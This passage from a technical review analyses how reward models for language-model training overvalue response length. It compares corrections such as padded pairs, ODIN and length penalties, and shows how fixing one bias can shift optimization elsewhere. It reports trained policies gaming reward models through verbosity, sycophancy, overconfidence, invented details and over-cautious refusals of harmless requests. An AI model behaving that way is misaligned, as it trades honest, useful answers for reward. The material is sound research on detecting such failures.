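| PPO with the existing reward model | 2,048 | 28.45% | 18.97% |
| PPO with one corrected reward model | 1,118 | 32.55% | 37.18% |
| PPO with the other corrected reward model | 1,072 | 30.69% | 36.06% |

(The main text and the appendix disagree about which corrected reward model produced which row. The rows are so similar that it hardly matters.)

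The length-controlled gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The six runs with corrected reward models scored between 34.54% and 39.37%, while the three with the existing reward model scored between 16.90% and 20.31%.

The plain win rate rose much less, by 2 to 4 points. In the better case, the length-controlled win rate rose by 18 points, about 14 of which came from the regression's adjustment for length. Winning slightly more often with half the text is still an improvement for most readers, but "twice the win rate" overstates how much more often the judge preferred the new responses.

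The lengths are probably in characters, although Kim and colleagues describe them as tokens. AlpacaEval normally counts characters, and the paper's histograms of response length, which the text discusses as word counts, extend only to about 400. An average of 2,061 characters is roughly 350 words, which would fit within that range.

The existing reward model has a strong length bias on test pairs, but surprisingly, PPO did not make the policy's responses any longer, perhaps because many were already at the generation limit. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy, they used the end-of-text token as padding, along with a standard software component that excludes padding tokens from the training loss. Unless their code works around this, the loss also excludes the real end-of-text token, so the policy is not trained to stop, and many of its responses would continue to the limit.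 This is a guess from the listed settings, but it would explain why the existing reward model left length unchanged and why shorter responses were so much better.

### How a near-chance reward model could train a better policy

Both corrected reward models scored close to chance on RewardBench, so it is surprising that either of them improved a policy at all.

The policy may have learned little from them except to write less. If the starting policy kept writing after answering the question, almost any reward that made it stop earlier would help. Kim and colleagues' ODIN policy is evidence against this, since its responses were even shorter, at 1,026, but its plain win rate was only 11.34%, far below the starting policy's. However, Kim and colleagues trained the ODIN policy with different software and settings, and their paper gives its maximum response length as 128 tokens in one place and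 1,024 in another. A limit of 128 tokens could have damaged the policy regardless of the reward model.

The corrected reward models may also be better at judging this policy's responses than their RewardBench scores suggest. RewardBench mostly tests whether they can choose between finished answers from other models. In PPO, they only have to rank samples from one policy, which may differ in ways as crude as whether they stay on the subject. Even a small preference, if consistent, can have a large effect over thousands of samples. One of the reward models had also become better at factual questions.

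The most informative additional run would drop the reward model and reward the policy only for coming close to 1,118 characters, as Singhal and colleagues did with other target lengths. If that policy also reached a length-controlled win rate of about 37%, the padded pairs would have contributed only a shorter target. If its win rate stayed near 19%, the policy trained with the corrected reward models must have learned something about content from them.

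A simpler check, which needs no training, would be to cut each of the starting policy's responses at the last complete sentence before 1,118 characters and run AlpacaEval again. A large improvement would suggest that the starting policy's main problem was failing to end its responses at the right point. Repeating the PPO runs from a policy without that problem would then show whether padded pairs help in a more typical case.

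### RRM and FiMi-RM

Best-of-N sampling shows a reward model's effect on length most clearly, because the policy stays the same. With eight samples per prompt, the responses that Liu and colleagues' ordinary reward model scored highest averaged 3,072 characters, while those RRM scored highest averaged 1,770. With 64 samples, the averages were 2,992 and 1,770, so sampling more responses did not make the selected ones longer for either reward model.

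These numbers also give a rough upper bound on the missing starting length. If RRM doesn't favor shorter responses, its choices should be at least as long as the policy's average response, so that average would be at most 1,770 characters. The ordinary reward model's best-of-8 choices would then be at least 74% longer than average.

Neither RRM nor ODIN is clearly better on these results. RRM produced shorter responses and higher plain win rates in both best-of-N settings and after DPO, where the win rate rose from 41.07% to 43.31%. ODIN produced the shortest DPO responses but lowered the plain win rate. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, ODIN's policy scored 8.39, RRM's 8.31 and the ordinary reward model's 7.27.

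Zhao and colleagues also put a plain length penalty into the comparison. Each cell shows how far average token length fell relative to the ordinary reward model:

| Setting | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 4% | 31% |
| DPO, Gemma2-9B | 6% | 20% | 29% |

FiMi-RM had the highest plain and length-controlled win rates in all four settings. The penalty raised or lowered the length-controlled rate by less than a point. But Zhao and colleagues used a fixed coefficient, so a larger penalty might have shortened responses as much as FiMi-RM did. The experiment doesn't show whether that would have reduced quality.

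ODIN's effect on length varied even within this study. It shortened Qwen's responses by 22% in best-of-8 sampling but by 4% after DPO. For the DPO runs, Zhao and colleagues used the reward models only to relabel 8,000 existing response pairs, so a reward model could affect length only by changing which response in a pair was labeled as preferred.

FiMi-RM seems to have prevented most, but not all, of the growth in Qwen's response length during DPO. The starting policy's responses probably averaged no more than 148 tokens, the average for the ordinary reward model's best-of-8 choices, because that model favors longer responses. After DPO, responses averaged 254 tokens with the ordinary reward model's labels and 174 with FiMi-RM's, which is growth of at least 72% and 18%. Some of the remaining growth may come from DPO itself, whose loss sums log probabilities over all the tokens in a response.

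### Small changes with DIR

DIR's effect on length was much smaller. After DPO, DIR shortened responses by 2% with one starting model and 7% with the other. A version of DPO with its own length correction shortened them by 1% and 7%. The paper reports higher win rates against the base model for DIR, but all the win rates are below 50%. Unless ties explain this, none of the DPO policies beat the model it started from.

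After PPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, responses averaged 679 tokens with DIR and 722 with ALBM, which restores a length reward when the prompt calls for it. The paper also reports 754 tokens for an "original baseline," which could mean the starting model or a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. DIR's 10% reduction means that training shortened the model's responses if the baseline is the starting model, but only that they were shorter than with an ordinary reward model if the baseline is the trained policy.

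The small effects may be due to the experimental setup rather than a weakness in DIR. The PPO runs lasted one epoch and updated only small added matrices, which limited how far the policy could move. The preference data also did little to train the ordinary reward model to favor length, since the chosen responses averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt.

### Holding length steady during training

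Li and colleagues' GRPO runs show the most obvious length inflation. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B's responses to Arena-Hard prompts, a set of difficult user requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR3, they averaged 1,178 tokens, less than 1% longer than before training, and the Arena-Hard score was 2.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-4B's responses still grew by 21% with GR3, compared with 108% without it.

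Arena-Hard scores have no length correction here, so the AlpacaEval results from the same policies are a useful check:

| Policy | Qwen3-4B, tokens | Qwen3-4B, LC win rate | Qwen3-8B, tokens | Qwen3-8B, LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 737 | 40.1% | 778 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1,993 | 33.9% | 1,670 | 53.5% |
| GR3 | 859 | 44.1% | 765 | 55.8% |

Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its length-controlled win rate by 6 points. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may therefore have come from longer responses.

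The reward model in these runs belongs to the Skywork family, whose models penalized wordy math solutions in Fein and colleagues' test. Chat responses still doubled in length during training. A developer who had tested such a reward model only on math could have expected training to shorten responses.

With GR3, response length rose and then fell during training. Li and colleagues say the method improves answers first and removes excess text later. Their settings suggest how this could happen. They convert the reward model's score to a value between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the score of a reference response, and the length factor is very weak, with $\alpha = 0.00133$. When a response scores the same as the reference, one that is twice the group's average length needs only about 0.003 extra points to make up for its length. Once the policy leads the reference by six points, the converted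 reward is close to its maximum and the longer response needs about 0.77 extra points, so the same coefficient matters far more late in training.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems, rewarding it for correct answers. On the test set MATH500, ordinary GRPO increased response length from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. GR3 reduced length to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. The training used no preference-trained reward model, so padded pairs could not have helped, just as they could not with the checklist rewards mentioned earlier.

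### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing methods within one study is usually fair if the policies had the same training. Comparisons between studies support few conclusions, because results can vary widely even for one method. Relative to the ordinary reward model, ODIN shortened responses by 50% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 35% in Liu and colleagues' and between 4% and 22% in Zhao and colleagues'. The method is nominally the same, so most of that range must come from the starting policies, data and training settings. The same factors could easily explain the difference between 45% for padded pairs and 29% for RRM.

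Absolute lengths are even harder to compare. In Zhao and colleagues' results, a token corresponds to 4.1 to 4.5 characters. At that rate, responses from Liu and colleagues' corrected DPO policy were about 400 tokens long, which is longer than those from Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected policies. Percentage changes don't depend on the unit, but there is still more to cut when a policy's responses start out long and rambling.

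Win rates depend on the opponent. Liu and colleagues compared their policies with GPT-4, Zhao and colleagues with their starting policy, and Kim and colleagues with Llama-2-7B-chat. A 52% win rate against GPT-4 is a stronger result than 62% against the starting policy.

When Kim and colleagues switched from Llama-2-7B-chat to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the corrected policies' length-controlled win rates dropped from about 37% to about 6%. They call these models judges, but such a large drop makes more sense if they were the opponents. The corrected policies still did better than the policy trained with the existing reward model, which won 2%. On plain win rate, the gap was about one point.

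None of the five studies compares padded pairs, length matching and a length penalty with one another. Kim and colleagues compare padding only with ODIN, and under different PPO settings. Zhao and colleagues include a penalty but neither padding nor matching. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* tests a penalty and several learned corrections, but not padded pairs.

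A fair comparison would train three reward models on the same preference data, one with padding, one with length matching, and an ordinary one to which a length penalty is applied. Every policy would start from the same model and go through the same training. The comparison would also adjust the penalty and the amount of padding until the policies' responses had about the same average length. A judge could then compare the responses directly, without a regression to remove the effect of length.

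## When removing the length preference does harm

Shorter responses help users only if the policy cuts text they didn't need. A length correction can also lower the scores of answers that need to be long, or push the policy toward another feature that the reward model overvalues. Standard reward model tests can miss both problems.

### Questions that need a long answer

A correction that treats every question alike will be wrong for some of them. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu and colleagues split WebGPT's test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter response. The reward models ranked these shares of the pairs wrongly:

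| Reward model | Errors when people preferred the longer response | Errors when people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people preferred the longer response. Both corrected models also did worse on those pairs than on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. If longer responses tend to be better, an unbiased reward model should show the opposite pattern, so these two probably penalize length. The increase in errors alone doesn't prove harm, since the ordinary reward model could get many of those pairs right just by favoring length. Splitting the pairs this way also doesn't show which questions need long answers, because a longer response may have won by being correct.

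The trained policies show the same pattern. Responses averaged 198 tokens before PPO, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 125 after training with the balanced one. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies, the balanced one won 25% of the time and lost 45%. On prompts where people had preferred the longer answer, it lost 56% of the time. GPT-4o may itself favor long responses, but that can't explain the result for ALBM, whose policy averaged 228 tokens, fewer than the ordinary one, and still beat it 37% to 28%.

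To address this problem, Bu and colleagues propose ALBM, which learns from the prompt how much length should count. In four further tests, with other datasets or base models, ALBM was always more accurate than balancing and ODIN, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only one.

Labeling an answer and its padded version as a tie avoids much of this harm, because a long answer can still earn a high score for its content. But a tie can be the wrong label when the prompt asks for length. If a user wants a 500-word speech, a version padded to 500 words may be better than the 300-word original. Developers can leave such prompts out when they create padded pairs.

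### Correcting a bias that people share

Overcorrection can also happen when the reward model had no excess preference to begin with. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran their augmentation separately for each of five features, and in every added pair the response with more of that feature lost. For two of the features, disagreement with people went up:

| Feature targeted | Miscalibration before | Miscalibration after | 95% interval for the change |
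|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 12.6% | 17.3% | −5.4 to 14.9 points |
| Sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% | −11.0 to 18.7 points |

They attribute both rises to overcorrection. The reward models had picked the more structured response about as often as people did, and the more flattering one less often, before training lowered both rates. The rises were direct effects of training against structure and sycophancy, so they don't show that padding for length makes a reward model worse on other features.

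Both intervals include zero, but the explanation fits the results for structure. The reward models and people each chose the structured version in roughly 89.5% of pairs, and training cut the reward models' rate by 10 points. If the reward models had changed their choices on random pairs, miscalibration would have risen by about $10 \times (0.895 - 0.105) \approx 7.9$ points, but it rose by 4.7.

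Length was a better target because the reward models chose padded versions far more often than people did. But four of the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' math test already penalized verbosity, and training such a model on the same 1,000 pairs could do harm. A developer should therefore compare the reward model's preferences with people's before training it on padded pairs.

Overcorrection can do great harm in one category and be easy to miss in others. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who reweighted preference pairs to reduce a reward model's biases. Accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Because those pairs now counted for less, the reward model began to favor refusals of harmless requests.

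### A length penalty that made answers worse

Bias substitution occurs when correcting one feature that a reward model overvalues shifts optimization pressure to another that it also overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues report an example in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the Skywork-Llama-8B score minus a length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each $\lambda$ setting (0, 4 and 8), for 600 steps each.

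| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while TriviaQA questions require a written answer. For each trivia question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct. The AUROC is the chance that it states higher confidence for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

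With the stronger penalty, responses were 17% shorter than without one and MMLU accuracy held steady, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4. Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence about where they started, so the penalty is the likely cause. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

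Lamparth and colleagues correctly describe the policy as overconfident, but its overconfidence grew mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for 4.

The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. Its 95% interval at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. This is very wide for 1,000 questions, which suggests that the four policies differed a lot. One or two bad runs could explain much of the average drop.

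The strength of the penalty seems to matter. At $\lambda = 4$, responses ended up about as long as before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be clear with four runs. The clear harm came at $\lambda = 8$, which pushed responses 11% below their starting length. There was little inflation to correct in the first place, since length grew by only 6% without a penalty. (Training cut responses off at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth.)

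### Why shorter answers might sound surer

Lamparth and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the policy drops its hedges. Language models often write more when they are unsure, partly because they add qualifications. At $\lambda = 8$, the roughly eight tokens of "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lower the reward by 0.64 points. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so leaving the hedge out raises the reward for two reasons.

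There is good evidence that reward models undervalue hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements expressing certainty and −1.86 to those expressing doubt. In the human preference data behind such models, raters did not favor expressions of certainty, but they tended to reject expressions of doubt. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model tested tended to rate the same response higher when it had a high confidence score attached than when it had a low one, though to varying degrees.

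But the experiment tested only part of the explanation. Lamparth and colleagues did not count hedges in the policy's responses or check whether the policy refused to answer more often, and a stated probability on a trivia question differs from a hedge in a chat response. Most importantly, leaving out a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong, so the explanation accounts better for the small rise in confidence than for the large fall in accuracy.

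Other weaknesses in the reward model may have contributed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who edited responses while keeping their length fixed. Of 17 features they tested, the reward model favored 10 that a language-model judge disliked, including made-up supporting details. A policy that learned to invent details might well get more trivia questions wrong, although nobody checked whether this one did.

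It is hard to predict which other behavior optimization will favor once the length preference is removed. When Miao and colleagues trained policies with a length penalty in an earlier study, they saw over-cautious refusals, which are nearly the opposite of overconfidence. They gave examples but did not compare these policies with an unpenalized one.

Removing the length preference might also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the post. Agreeing with someone may take fewer words than explaining why they are wrong, so pressure for brevity could favor sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy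 abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back.

A developer could try correcting the bias against hedging along with length. Fein and colleagues removed a direction for hedging from five reward models, much as they had done for verbosity. Afterward, a model still scored the direct version higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored the hedged version higher when it had ranked them wrongly. That is close to the right behavior, and it would weaken the incentive to drop hedges.

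### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved. This holds even if the set includes the true quality of every response.

The proof describes each response with three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them up, although only quality should count. The correction removes length completely, leaving confidence plus quality. In the test set, the three numbers are unrelated, and the test scores don't depend on which policy the developer will train.

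The result of training does depend on it. If the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution and each feature has a variance of one, removing the reward for length changes the trained policy's average of feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the feature's correlation with length among the starting policy's responses and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

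| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more unearned confidence |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, so confidence falls instead of rising. The negative sign here matches the case of hedging, and the argument works either way.)

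In the last row, the starting policy's longer responses are usually better, so rewarding length had favored good answers by accident. In the row above, the shorter responses are more confident, and confidence rises once length no longer affects the reward. The developer sees the same test scores in all four cases.

The corrected reward in this example has no length preference. Training on tied padded pairs could at most achieve the same result, so the theorem also applies to padding, however good the rewrites are.

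Test scores still have some value despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. The proof also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. A developer who samples from that policy can weight each response in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate how the trained policy would behave. The estimate is unreliable if training would favor responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

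### A retest and a survey of 30 methods

A length correction can do well on the metric used to test it and still fail in use. Post-hoc calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all prompts, but not among responses to the same prompt. To see whether the remaining correlation mattered, Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models each pick the best of 64 responses, with and without calibration.

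On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibrated choices had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against the uncalibrated ones. Two reward models got significantly worse and two got significantly better. On GSM8K, accuracy with AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy with the other four reward models changed by less than a percentage point. Most of these effects are small, and the researchers did not tune the calibration for each reward model, but the overall correlation did not predict which reward models would get worse.

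They also retested the linear probe, which Fein and Lamparth had helped develop. The probe raised the AlpacaEval win rate for four reward models but lowered it to 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, a bigger drop than any from calibration.

The same paper surveys 30 published works on correcting reward biases. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or in the retest. In one of these, Singhal and colleagues' length balancing produced a policy that won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on Stack but only 44% on RLCD. Another 12 works reported better policies without checking enough other features to rule out substitution, and the remaining 13 gave too little evidence to classify. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

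Kim and colleagues' padded pairs are among the 12. Lamparth and colleagues point out that their main accuracy test contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so it can't detect a penalty on length.

This doesn't mean that the 12 methods failed, because the standard allows no change in any other unwanted feature, and developers can only measure the features they think of. Some methods came closer than others. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, found that the refusal rate on harmless requests in best-of-N sampling was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher with Crome than with the ordinary reward model.

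### Tests on the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing what a policy does under the original and the corrected reward model. Their main tests are these:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run best-of-N sampling or a short training run with each reward model, from the same starting policy | A correction that does well on fixed tests but makes responses worse |
| Compare length, stated confidence and sycophancy in the two sets of responses | A bias that has moved |
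| Judge quality independently of the reward model, for example against known answers | Gains that exist only in the reward |
| Repeat with a starting policy from another model family | A result that depends on the policy |
| Apply the correction at several strengths | Whether a weaker correction would avoid the harm |
| Compare the spread of scores before and after | A change of scale that alters training |
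| Measure the link between reward and length among responses to one prompt | A bias that disappears only on average across prompts |

The spread of scores matters because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$, even though the rankings stay the same. Training on padded pairs could change the spread without affecting accuracy.

A developer can test several strengths of padding by varying the share of padded pairs in the training data. If a small share improves the policy and a large one makes it worse, the developer has used too many padded pairs. If every share makes it worse, the padding has probably stopped the reward model from rewarding something useful.

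### Whether padded pairs could discourage hedging

The GRPO experiment used a penalty that charges for every token, including those in a hedge. Padded pairs made only of filler don't do that, but they could still make hedging less rewarding. Suppose a reward model takes off 0.50 points for a hedge of eight tokens and adds 0.20 points for the extra length. With these invented numbers, adding the hedge changes the score as follows:

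| Correction | Effect of the hedge | Effect of its length | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Filler pairs labeled as ties, if they remove the length preference exactly | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Filler pairs in which the padded version loses, if they reverse the preference | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| Length penalty of 0.08 points per token | −0.50 | +0.20 − 0.64 | −0.94 |

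The reward for length had been offsetting part of the penalty on hedging. Even perfect ties would remove that offset, although the effect is much smaller here than with the length penalty.

Padding made of hedges would affect the reward model more directly, and the effect would depend on the label. The reward model starts out scoring hedged responses too low. If the hedged version always loses, training lowers its score further. A tie label would raise its score but would also teach the model to ignore hedges. Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded responses always lose, and the sample rewrite in their paper adds a hedge. If many of the others did too, training could have strengthened the bias against hedging. Hedging was not one of the five features they tested.

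No published study seems to have trained a policy with padded pairs and then measured its hedging or stated confidence. An experiment could reuse most of the GRPO setup, but with a reward model that clearly favors padded responses, so that there is a bias to correct. It would compare six versions of the reward:

- the reward model trained on ordinary pairs only
- the same model with extra ordinary pairs, to control for the added training
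- the same model with filler pairs labeled as ties
- the same model with filler pairs in which the padded version loses
- the same model with hedged pairs in which the hedged version loses
- the original reward model with a length penalty, set so that responses end up about as long as with the tied filler pairs

Before training any policy, the developer would score correct and incorrect answers with and without a hedge. This takes little compute and would show whether padding had changed how the reward model treats uncertainty. The developer would then use each reward to train policies from two model families, with at least four runs per combination because the original results varied so much. That makes at least 48 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment. Besides measuring length, accuracy and stated confidence, the developer would count hedges in ordinary chat responses, separately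 for questions the policy tends to get right and wrong.

If the length penalty alone lowered TriviaQA accuracy, the cause would probably be that it penalizes every token, and padding would be the safer correction. If the tied filler pairs also lowered accuracy, removing the reward for length would itself harm that policy, and better padding would not help. If hedges became rarer only when the hedged pairs were used, developers could avoid the problem by keeping statements of confidence out of the padding.
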